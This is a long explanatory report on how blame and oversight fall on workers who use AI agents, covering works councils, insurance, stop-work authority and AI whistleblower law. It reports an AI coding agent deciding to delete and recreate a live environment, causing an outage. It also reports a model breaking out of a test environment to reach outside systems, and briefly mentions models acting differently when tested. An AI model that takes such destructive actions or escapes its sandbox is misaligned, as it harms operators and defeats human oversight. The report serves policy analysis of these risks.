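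Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Elish also said that not every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. After the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press coverage and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer, because the technicians could not have known that it had malfunctioned. But Elish warned that people who believe an accident was their fault may not use their legal rights. A clerk who feels guilty about the forged invoice might agree to repay money she does not owe.

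Another of Elish's examples later ended in a criminal conviction. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a person, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, an employee whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. According to the police, she had been streaming a television programme, so she was partly to blame, but Uber had given her a task that people do badly, staying alert while a machine does nearly all the work.

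### "User error" at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, one of Amazon's cloud services was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to it. The agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the outage affected a single tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

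Amazon also said it was a "coincidence" that AI was involved and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool. Gizmodo agrees that a person could have made the same error, but notes that an AI agent made this one. The permissions were a serious fault, as Amazon says, but a company's access system determines what its engineers can do, so "user error" is at best an incomplete explanation. After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which it could have done earlier.

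Amazon used the same phrase in March 2026 about an outage on its shopping site. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company did acknowledge that its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have. According to a CNBC report cited by Fortune (2026), an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but somebody deleted the reference before a staff meeting about the outages.

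Amazon, where both outages happened, wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and closely monitored adoption, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. It also reportedly steered them towards Kiro and away from competitors' tools. Amazon has said that it does not require teams to use AI, and there is no evidence that either engineer was trying to meet the target, so the link to a mandate is circumstantial. But more frequent use gives an agent more chances to make mistakes, and a company that sets a target for use should plan for those mistakes.

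Senior managers can also be held to account for systems they do not control. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 technology executives. Two-thirds said this applied to them, and only 11% felt completely prepared for the scale of agent deployment. IBM sells software for governing AI, so it has an interest in publicising the problem. Unlike the clerk, though, a chief technology officer can change an agent's permissions or delay its introduction.

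### What a written objection changes

Suppose that two weeks before the forged invoice arrived, the clerk had emailed her manager to say that the agent accepted new bank details without any check, that she had no time to catch a forgery, and that somebody should phone the supplier whenever the details changed. She kept using the agent in the meantime.

Her email would make it much harder for the company to discipline her for carelessness or recover the loss from her. The supplier could also use it to show that the company had been well placed to prevent the fraud, and the vendor could use it to argue that the company had knowingly accepted the risk. If an agent injures someone, an ignored warning may help the victim win punitive damages in an American court. In California, where insurers may not pay punitive damages, the company would have to pay them itself. These risks give a manager good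 reason to fix the problem or at least answer the email.

The email also carries risks for the clerk. It proves that she knew about the danger, so a court may judge her more harshly if she goes on approving payments without checking them. In the United States, her employer may be able to dismiss her if she complains on her own, so she is safer if several clerks sign the email. Under section 2802, a Californian employee loses her right to indemnity for obeying an unlawful direction if she believed at the time that it was unlawful. The clerk therefore risks losing indemnity if she writes that an order is illegal and then obeys it, a risk she avoids if she writes only that the agent makes mistakes.

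German civil servants have a formal procedure for shifting responsibility. A federal official who doubts that an order is lawful must tell her superior and, if the superior upholds the order, the next manager up. If that manager confirms it, she must obey but is no longer personally responsible. This protection does not apply if the order violates human dignity or if she can recognise that obeying would be an offence. Ordinary employees have no equivalent right. Some American nurses' unions use "assignment despite objection" forms, on which a nurse records that she considers an assignment unsafe but is accepting it. The form is evidence of the warning but does not protect her from discipline or a licensing complaint.

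Employees also need to feel able to object. In the IBM survey that Canadian HR Reporter describes, 76% of employees felt safe questioning or overriding AI where the head of human resources shared responsibility for choosing which decisions to leave to people. Where human resources only gave advice, the figure was 43%. Companies that give the department this role may also treat their staff better in other ways, so the survey does not show that the arrangement caused the difference.

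### Insurers' conditions

Insurance can make a company take the clerk's warning more seriously. Companies usually insure against payment fraud through a crime or cyber policy, often with a separate, much lower limit for losses when a fraudster tricks staff into paying. Many policies cover a payment to new bank details only if the company first confirmed the details another way, such as by calling a phone number already on file. Under such a policy, the company would have to follow the clerk's suggestion to be covered. Insurers may also dispute whether a policy written for fraud that tricks employees applies when the fraudster tricks an AI agent instead.

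Insurers are becoming more cautious about AI in general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to outsiders. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude claims arising from generative AI by adding standard clauses drafted by the insurance data company Verisk. Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. Others sell separate cover for AI failures. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering one such policy in 2025 through insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first assesses how well an AI system works, and the policy can pay if the system later performs worse. Such cover could be useful after a vendor replaces an agent's model.

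Insurers normally learn about a company's controls from its managers, not from the clerks who carry them out. If the finance director stated on the application that staff phone suppliers about every change of bank details, and the agent has since replaced those calls, the insurer may refuse to cover the loss from a forged invoice. The clerk may be the first to notice that the calls have stopped.

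## What studies show about worker participation in technology decisions

There is little research on whether companies choose or run AI agents better when staff have a say, though an accounts clerk, for example, may be the first to notice that an agent pays invoices without checking new bank details. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project on German works councils that runs until September 2028, calls the role of workers' voice in the introduction of AI "largely unstudied". Most of the available numbers come from research on robots, older digital technology and industrial accidents.

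### An experiment in three German manufacturing firms

The closest thing to a direct test of worker participation is an experiment by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes the work, which involved three German manufacturing firms and a simulated algorithmic management system. Such systems are software that takes over some of a manager's tasks, such as allocating work. Workers took part in a laboratory experiment that altered the simulated system in ways that affected both the firm's productivity and the quality of their jobs. Workers, managers and works council representatives then consulted and agreed on a design that improved job quality and, in the participants' judgement, preserved the productivity gains.

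That last result is an opinion, not a measurement of output in a working factory. It is still useful evidence, because managers have little reason to approve a design they expect to cost them money. But the system was simulated, and it is easier to agree on a design when nobody has quarterly targets to meet or orders to fill. Milanez calls for further research with more participants, and in other sectors and countries, to substantiate the findings.

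People who cite the experiment tend to leave out this qualification. A summary of the article by Aloisi and De Stefano, who want EU legislation on bargaining over such systems, reports only that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. The experiment supports the more modest claim that the two aims can be compatible. It cannot show how often they are compatible, and all three firms were in a country where managers are used to negotiating with works councils.

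### What works councils have achieved

Case studies follow real negotiations but cover only a few companies. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026), published in the journal Work and Occupations, compares works councils' attempts to influence AI tools at three German information and communications technology companies. It examines the conditions under which workers can gain influence over such decisions. All three councils have the same statutory rights, so the law alone cannot explain why one achieves more than another. But the industry is unusual, because a council whose members include software developers can question a vendor more effectively than one elected by warehouse staff.

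The telecommunications company Deutsche Telekom is an example of what a strong works council can obtain. Its group works council and management have signed several agreements on digital technology since 2016. They have also produced a manifesto on how the company decides about new AI systems, a digital roadmap and a more flexible kind of agreement for IT. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* presents the company as a model for American employers and unions, but one large company with an unusually active council is weak evidence about the average workplace.

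Co-determination is one of several possible sources of worker influence. Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady compared call centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. Worker representatives in both countries protected employees' privacy and discretion when the companies introduced remote monitoring and workforce management software. They used different means, including co-determination rights, enforcement of data protection law and established forms of cooperation with management. Doellgast concluded that legal rights are crucial but that "there are different ways to get there, depending on the country" (quoted by Greco (2023), in *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers*).

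In *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a wider comparison for the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) found that negotiations over AI were more effective where employers could not easily avoid them. The clerk's company would have less reason to compromise with its works council if it could move invoice processing to a contractor without one. They also stress support for collective representation and solidarity that includes less protected workers.

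The best evidence on ordinary practice comes from the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded research institute in Berlin. In *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) surveyed managers at German companies with works councils, covering 385 companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025. They also interviewed council members, mostly chairs, at 224 of these companies in 2024 and 233 in 2025. The share of companies regularly using at least one AI application rose from 50% to 62%.

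In 2025, 53% of the councils said they were involved in introducing new technologies, 44% in monitoring their use and only 35% in planning them. These answers concern new technology in general, not just AI. German law requires employers to consult the council at the planning stage, so the 35% figure suggests that many employers involve the council late or not at all. If the council is involved late, the company may already have signed the contract with the vendor, leaving a council that dislikes the agent to argue about its settings. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack describe two "worlds" of about equal size, one cooperative and one in which councils must repeatedly fight for rights they already have.

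The share of councils that said management gave them enough information to understand the AI in use rose from 25% to 37%. Only 17% had used their right to bring in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense, hardly more than the year before. In 28% of cases, councils and management disagreed about what counted as AI, a dispute that may partly be about who pays for such experts.

The number of companies with a specific AI agreement rose from 4 to 31. Part of that rise could be due to differences in which companies were surveyed, but among the 160 that took part in both years, the number rose from 2 to 12. Most companies with a works council still have no such agreement, although a general IT agreement may cover some of the same issues.

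The survey is limited evidence that participation works. Its sample included only companies with councils, so it cannot show what difference a council makes. It also left out companies with fewer than 50 employees and concentrated on industries with more potential for AI. It found that employees accepted AI more readily where the council was involved, but a company with good labour relations would probably have both. heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* reports that employees in companies with involved councils also complain less about intensified work. However, the researchers interviewed managers and council members, so this is at best a second-hand account of what employees think.

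In 2025, 40 companies reported abandoning an AI application in IT after a pilot, 21 in human resources and 15 in procurement. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack attribute many of these decisions to excessive expectations rather than to objections from works councils.

### Whether representation slows the adoption of technology

According to heise online, German employers say co-determination delays digital projects, and Krzywdzinski accepts that consultation may occasionally slow a rollout but considers the time well spent. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether companies with works councils or unions end up with less technology.

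*Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence* (Cazes, 2023), a chapter of the OECD's annual employment report, found no econometric research on AI itself and reviewed studies of automation instead. One study it cites, by Onorato, found that OECD countries with higher union membership used fewer robots. Another, by Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, used a 2016 survey in which German managers rated how well their workplace was equipped with digital technology compared with others in their sector. On a ten-point scale, managers at workplaces with a works council gave ratings about 0.3 points lower than managers at otherwise similar workplaces without one.

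That difference is small and did not appear in workplaces with more than 500 employees. Where many people did physically demanding work, councils seemed to encourage digital technology, perhaps because it reduced the physical strain. The ratings are also subjective, and managers who have just spent months negotiating over software may rate their workplace as further behind than it is.

*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) found the opposite. Among more than 20,000 European workplaces, those with employee representation made more use of robots and other advanced digital tools. Like the German study, this one compares workplaces at a single point in time, so it can't show whether representation encourages employers to adopt technology or whether employees organise after their employer announces it.

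The most detailed study, *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025), followed individual workers as well as workplaces. It linked German employment records to a survey showing which plants installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. It matched production workers at these plants with similar workers at plants without robots, based on industry, occupation and whether the plant had a works council. It then compared how each pair fared and whether the gap differed at plants with works councils.

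Councils did not make plants less likely to install robots, but they did seem to change the effects on workers. After the robots arrived, workers in plants with a council were about four percentage points more likely to stay with their employer than the comparison predicted. This effect appeared only where labour was plentiful and workers were therefore cheap to replace. Workers in routine manual jobs avoided wage cuts that their counterparts without a council suffered, a difference of about 3.5%.

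Findeisen and colleagues also made a simpler comparison of up to 187 plants that were using robots for the first time, some with works councils and some without. Plants with councils had about as many robots per worker as the others, but the share of robots that were big, fenced-off machines, which tend to be more productive, was 17 percentage points higher. The share of staff in training was also 14.5 percentage points higher in council plants while the robots were being installed, compared with about five points higher before. Value added per worker was about 12% higher in council plants before the robots, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 30% higher afterwards.

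One explanation is that a council raises the cost of replacing people, so management drops projects with little benefit and buys better equipment for the rest. If this also held for AI agents, a company with a council would be less likely to buy one just to save a few clerks' salaries. But Findeisen and colleagues say their plant comparison does not identify causal effects. A well-run company might have a council, good robots and high productivity without the council having caused the other two.

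A Finnish reform provides firmer evidence, though not about technology. Since 1991, employees of firms with at least 150 staff have had a right to representation on the board or an advisory council. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) compared how affected and unaffected firms changed after the reform. Because the law determined which firms were affected, the comparison is less likely to reflect the quality of management. Representation raised labour productivity and, during a recession, reduced involuntary job losses. It improved job quality slightly at most. The reform was mainly meant to help management and staff communicate, and employees on an advisory council have much less power than a German works council.

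None of this research measures delay very well. The studies count a plant whose managers wanted robots in 2015 but got them in 2018, after long negotiations, the same as a plant that installed them at once. So the employers could be right that councils delay adoption by months, even though they do not reduce the number of robots in the end.

### Unions, safety committees and injuries

Injuries and deaths are more objective evidence about participation than opinions about software, because they do not depend on how anyone feels about the employer. In *Coal Mine Safety*, Alison Morantz (2013) compared unionised and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. After allowing for other differences between the mines, she found roughly 15% to 30% fewer traumatic injuries and 30% to 80% fewer deaths in the unionised ones. The range for deaths is wide because fatal accidents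 are rare.

The same unionised mines reported more injuries in total. Morantz attributes this to unionised miners being more willing to report minor injuries, or to their employers recording them more fully, so she relies on severe injuries, which are difficult to hide. A researcher who counted every reported injury could have concluded that unions made mines more dangerous. Error reports about AI agents could mislead in the same way, since a department where people feel free to complain will log more mistakes.

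The union could plausibly have caused the difference. The United Mine Workers' national contract sets up a safety committee at each mine, and if the committee finds an imminent danger, the company must follow its recommendation to withdraw miners from the area. But mines seldom gain or lose a union, so the study mostly compares different mines instead of the same mine before and after a change. Older, larger or better-managed mines may be safer for reasons the data do not capture. Earlier research on the 1970s and 1980s did not find a benefit. The study is good evidence that unionised mines were safer in this period, and moderately good evidence that the union was part of the reason.

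*Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995) used a 1990 survey of British workplaces to study joint health and safety committees. Manufacturing plants where unions chose all the employee members of the committee had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than plants where management alone decided on safety. This is weaker evidence of causation than the evidence from the mines, because the survey covers each plant only once and managers who take safety seriously may both set up a committee and prevent accidents in other ways. The study could also understate the benefit of committees if plants set them up because they had a bad safety record.

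More recent data cover AI, but not injuries. Cazes analysed a 2019 survey of 45,420 workplaces in 33 European countries, which asked about risks such as heavy lifting and noise. She counted a workplace as using AI if it had robots that worked alongside people, wearable devices, or software that monitored staff or set their pace. Most people would not call much of this technology AI. Its use was associated with a reduction in heavy lifting, which was four percentage points larger in workplaces with a health and safety committee or representative and three points larger in those with a works council.

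Not every result favoured representation. Among workplaces that used performance-monitoring software, repetitive arm movements were more common in those with representatives. Cazes suggests that employees may have sought representation because the work was bad, and she treats the whole analysis as descriptive.

The same chapter reports a survey of 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Among workers who used AI, those whose company consulted staff about new technology were nine percentage points more likely to say AI had improved their health and safety. As Cazes points out, being consulted may simply make people think better of the software. An accounts clerk who helped choose the payment agent might rate it highly even if she still has only 12 seconds to check each invoice.

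### How many workers have a union or works council

About 10% of employees in the United States belonged to a union in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Membership was about a third of public sector employees but only about 6% of those in private companies. In finance, insurance and professional services, where much of the work involves documents and data, it is around 2% or less. There is no equivalent official count of unionised workplaces. Across OECD countries, average union membership fell from 33% of employees in 1985 to 16% in 2019, according to Cazes.

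German works councils cover far more people, but they are concentrated in large workplaces. Findeisen and colleagues cite 2015 figures showing that 41% of workers had a council. The share was 9% in workplaces with five to 50 employees and 89% in those with more than 500. The German Economic Institute's more recent estimate is lower, at about a third of private-sector employees, though the two figures may not cover the same workers. Only about 9% of workplaces large enough to elect a council had one in 2016, and that share has fallen since.

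Large German workplaces are also among the most likely to use generative AI, Friedrich and Kagerl (2026) found in *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben*. The share of all German workplaces using it rose from 5% in 2023 to 24% in 2025. In the Weizenbaum survey, companies used or tested AI most often in IT (55%), administration (47%) and sales and marketing (45%). An accounts clerk at a big German company will therefore usually have a works council when the payment agent is introduced, while a clerk at a firm with 30 employees usually won't.

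Even a strong council can negotiate only over tools that the employer introduces or knows about. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (2026), based on a survey of nearly 10,000 German employees, found that 64% used AI tools at work but only 20% used them frequently. Some employees began using the tools on their own, so there was no management decision for a council to discuss beforehand.

The pattern is less favourable to office workers in the United States. The industries with the most work for document-handling agents are among those with the fewest union members, and US companies consult their staff about new technology roughly half as often as companies in Germany or Britain, according to the OECD survey of manufacturing and finance. The National Labor Relations Board normally places office clerks and production workers in separate bargaining units, so a clerk at a unionised factory may have no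 union in her own department. A German works council represents both production and office workers.

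## Whether worker objections can serve as safety checks on agents

An accounts clerk who can delay the use of an AI agent may protect her company's suppliers and customers as well as herself. If workers in many workplaces could do this, they would form a distributed safety check, with each group able to notice problems with an agent and delay or stop its use in their own workplace. The idea is attractive because it requires no new regulator. But most of the rights involved exist for other purposes, and workers who find a fault may have no way to tell anyone outside their workplace.

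### The case for a distributed check

A vendor can test an agent only on the problems it thinks of before release. The agent then processes real invoices at thousands of companies, and the first person to see it go wrong is usually someone like the clerk. She did not choose the agent, so she has less reason than the finance director to believe it works. Clerks elsewhere use the same agent with different suppliers, so a fault hidden in one department may show up in another. Some of these workplaces have a works council or union that can delay the agent's use without waiting for a regulator to investigate.

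Nobody seems to have published a full argument that worker objections can serve as safety checks on AI agents, but several writers come close. According to *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025), organisations that represent workers can raise concerns that others might overlook. An article in IPS Journal argues that involving workers prevents managers from rushing to buy hyped technology that may harm the company. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues on democratic grounds that unions act for the public when they bargain over AI.

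*Unions for AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the closest proposal to using worker objections as a safety check on agents, but it covers workers at AI companies. It proposes a union of engineers and data scientists from competing labs, which could slow unsafe work at several labs at once and protect members who report problems. Those engineers would have far more influence over the model than clerks who are required to use it, but there are many more clerks.

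Some evidence suggests that people notice incidents that automated monitoring misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. Those people may not have been office workers, so the figure is better evidence of the limits of monitoring than of what office workers notice.

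De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, asked 202 workers what an AI system should be like for tasks they knew well, such as whether it should be practical or imaginative. A language model then read news reports of 214 workplace incidents and judged whether the AI had shown the opposite of a trait workers wanted, and whether the incident would have happened without it. By this method, 83.6% of the incidents involved a trait that workers did not want.

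That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because the most common mismatch was an AI that gave "basic" answers where workers wanted "precise" ones, and almost any error could count as a lack of precision. The surveyed workers were also not the people involved in the incidents. The study suggests that workers know what their tasks require, but it can't show that they would have caught the faults in time.

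### What a working check needs

A worker can stop a payment agent from sending money to a fraudster only if she sees the fault and knows enough to recognise it as one. She or her representatives also need the power to stop the agent and protection from reprisal for doing so, and they must act before the money is sent. Other companies benefit only if there is also a way to warn them.

The table rates each channel on these six points. The ratings are rough judgements about a typical case, and a good contract or a hostile manager could change several of them.

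| Channel | Sight of the fault | Technical knowledge | Power to stop | Protection from reprisal | Speed | Route to warn others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious or disability exemption | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Refusing dangerous work | Strong | Weak | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Refusing illegal or unprofessional acts | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial |
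| German works council | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| French works council (CSE) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| US duty to bargain | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Union contract clause | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Weak | Partial |
| Group protest without a union | Strong | Weak | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial |
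| Data protection law | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Written objection to a manager | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |

No channel for objections is strong on technical knowledge or on warning others. Cazes calls the lack of AI expertise among unions and employers' organisations one of their major challenges, and expects the technology's rapid change to make it worse. German council members can't warn others about trade secrets that the employer has expressly marked as confidential, which may include what the vendor told them about the agent. American unions do somewhat better at warning others because one union often represents staff at many companies.

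Workers who see an agent's faults can usually act only within their own work. The bodies that can delay a whole rollout hear about the faults second-hand and take longer to act. A religious exemption slightly weakens the check, because it removes a sceptical worker and leaves the agent to colleagues who trust it more.

### Stop-work authority

Many oil, chemical and construction companies give every worker, including contractors' staff, the authority to halt a job that looks unsafe. In 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the United States made this compulsory for offshore oil and gas (30 CFR 250.1930). Anyone on the facility may stop work or decline a task, without fear of reprisal, if it creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work may resume only when the person with ultimate authority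 on the facility decides that the danger has passed, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

An offshore worker can halt a job to protect a colleague or the sea without first having to convince anyone. This right is much broader than the one in the general safety regulation that the Supreme Court upheld in *Whirlpool*, which lets employees avoid only dangers to themselves.

The authority to stop work is useless if nobody recognises the danger. Workers on Deepwater Horizon already had this authority under company policy in April 2010. The crew misread a pressure test showing that the well was not sealed and carried on, and eleven people died in the explosion. A clerk with 12 seconds to approve a forged invoice that looks like any other likewise has no reason to press a stop button.

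Toyota's system for defects is a better model for office work. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The assembly line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, and Toyota encourages them because a defect is cheaper to fix early. A payment agent could have a similar button that holds one payment, alerts a supervisor, and blocks all payments to new bank details if nobody resolves the problem within an hour.

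Even then, the clerk would stop only her own company's agent. A worker who halts a drilling job usually stops the whole hazard, but a software fault continues at every other company using the same agent.

### How likely it is that somebody catches a fault

Suppose ten workplaces use the same faulty payment agent. Each has a 20% chance of having an effective channel for worker objections, and a workplace with one has a 30% chance of catching the fault. Each workplace therefore has a 6% chance of catching it (0.2 × 0.3). If the workplaces find faults independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.94^10, or about 46%. With 50 workplaces, it would be about 95%.

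These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If only 6% of workplaces had an effective channel, roughly the share of American private-sector employees in a union, the chance for ten workplaces would drop to 17%.

The chance of catching the fault also drops if every workplace relies on the same vendor documents. In the extreme case, either everyone who reads the documents can see the fault or nobody can. The chance that anyone can see it is then 30%, and the chance that at least one of the ten workplaces has an effective channel is 89% (1 − 0.8^10), which gives about 27% overall. Adding workplaces would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 30%. A works council that gets the clerks to run last month's invoices through the agent therefore adds more to the check than another council that reads the manual.

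When one workplace finds the fault, the other nine are protected only if it warns them and they act in time. With such warnings, each company's chance of avoiding the loss is 46%, compared with 6% if each has to find the fault itself.

Warnings can also be wrong. If ten workplaces shared warnings and each independently had a 6% chance of wrongly condemning a sound agent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one false alarm reached all ten. A company that receives a warning should check its own agent, perhaps with tighter payment limits in the meantime, rather than switch it off automatically.

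### Where a warning can go

Workers today have almost nowhere to send a safety warning about an agent. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses (events that almost caused harm), and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also found little research on how to help members of the public report voluntarily, for example when they lack technical knowledge.

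The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but this duty mostly covers harm that has already happened. If a clerk spots a forged invoice and stops an agent from paying it, no harm has occurred, so there would be nothing to report even if the agent counted as high-risk. The duty therefore leaves out near misses, which are most of what a successful safety check produces.

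The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts near misses. But De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues explain that editors review each submission and that its supporting sources are mostly news reports. When a clerk blocks a payment, there will be no news report to support a submission.

### Whose interests workers defend

A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* notes that workers commonly take action over their own safety but much less often over matters such as air pollution that don't directly affect their work. The law reinforces this tendency. A German works council's strongest right over an agent concerns the monitoring of workers, so the council will talk about monitoring even if its members worry more about the agent misdirecting payments.

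Workers' interests sometimes coincide with other people's. The journalists who challenged Politico's AI tools were defending their readers as well as their jobs. A clerk who expects to be blamed for a wrong payment has a good reason to prevent it. But if an agent adds a small unauthorised charge to customers' bills and makes the accounts department's work easier, the customers are worse off and the staff have little reason to complain.

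Clerks who fear for their jobs may exaggerate an agent's faults. This is less of a problem with specific reports than with general claims that the agent is unreliable, because a manager can check, for example, whether the agent paid a particular invoice twice.

Someone replying to *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, another post on the forum, doubts that unions or workers care as much about safety as management does. *Unions for AI safety?* answers a similar doubt by arguing that workers need not be more cautious than their managers, as long as managers who must bargain with a union are more cautious than those who decide alone. This is a good answer, since an agent that needs two parties' agreement will face more scrutiny than one that needs only one party's. But requiring both to agree will also delay more agents that work well.

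### Delay and the pace of updates

Delay does more harm when the agent is safer than the process it replaces. If clerks misdirect five payments in every 10,000 and the agent would misdirect two, a three-month negotiation causes 30 additional misdirected payments at a company that pays 100,000 invoices in that time. A works council that wants to reduce errors should ask how often the clerks make mistakes as well as how often the agent does. A short trial with a low payment limit would help answer both questions with less delay than a long argument over the vendor's claims.

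A related worry, raised in a comment on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, is that if staff slow down development at one unionised AI company, a non-union rival becomes more likely to build the most advanced AI first. This objection is serious for AI labs but weaker for an accounts department. A competitor that adopts the payment agent earlier may save money, but it will also be the first to suffer from the agent's faults.

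Vendors update agents faster than councils can review them, so councils do better to negotiate limits that apply to every version, such as requiring a person to phone the supplier before any payment goes to new bank details. Such a rule needs no technical expertise, though the council should make sure that the company doesn't later let the agent make the phone calls.

### Dangers a workplace cannot see

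Some faults are too rare for one person to notice. A clerk who handles 40 payments a day sees about 10,000 a year. If the agent fails once in every million payments, she would encounter on average one failure per century of work. Ten companies with 20 such clerks each would process two million payments a year and could expect about two failures, but each failure would look like an isolated accident unless somebody compared the reports.

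Other dangers arise before an agent reaches any customer. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) favour giving workers a say in AI but concentrate on systems that companies adapt from large general-purpose models. They concede that training such a model costs too much, and is too large a task, for any community-based process. A council can restrict what the payment agent does with a supplier's invoice, but it cannot find out whether the underlying model behaves differently when it detects a test.

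*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No customer's employee could have prevented this, because only people inside OpenAI could have warned of the risk beforehand.

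### Whistleblowers at AI companies

Staff at AI companies have had good reason to keep quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. According to Sayidali and colleagues, ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks the employees feared were not yet illegal.

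California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of this problem. It applies to developers of the AI models that require the most computing power. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee of these developers who reports a violation to the authorities, for example if the company hides a critical safety incident or publishes misleading statements about its safety measures.

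A smaller group may also report dangers that involve no legal violation. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with authority to investigate. The statute also bars contracts that prevent such reports, according to the text on FindLaw. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and inform the board every quarter.

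SB 53 covers a danger only if it arises from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping to create a biological weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight or evading control. Suppose an engineer discovers that a model will pay forged invoices at thousands of companies. The losses might exceed $1 billion in total but would probably not come from a single incident. If the company has also broken no law, SB 53 does not clearly protect the engineer.

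The law also leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Lawmakers removed them in a late change to the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. One critic complained to the San Francisco Public Press that lawmakers had "winnowed" the protections down to certain people and certain threats. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a large developer, so a lawsuit by the employee is probably the greater deterrent. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a recent suit in which a former engineer alleges that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot Grok.

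A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would set a lower threshold. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues explain that it would cover employees' warnings of "substantial and specific" dangers to national security or to the public's health or safety. In June 2026 Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that offered nearly identical protections and extended them to contractors. AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, wants courts to presume retaliation if an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a report. It also wants protection for employees whose visas depend on their jobs. The original bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

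Whistleblower protection still depends on someone noticing a danger and being willing to risk their career to report it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September, citing that summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". They asked first for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits, and mentioned whistleblower protection only as a further measure. That order seems right, because audits don't depend on an employee coming forward.

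### Whistleblowers at companies that use AI

Employees elsewhere can face similar reprisals. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) reports on a government worker whose data showed that an AI tool was hurting veterans' claims. The agency approved his blog and then let him go. In *AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints* (Romero, 2026), an AI expert says the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group, fired her for raising compliance concerns. Both workers had expert knowledge or data that a clerk with a few screenshots would lack.

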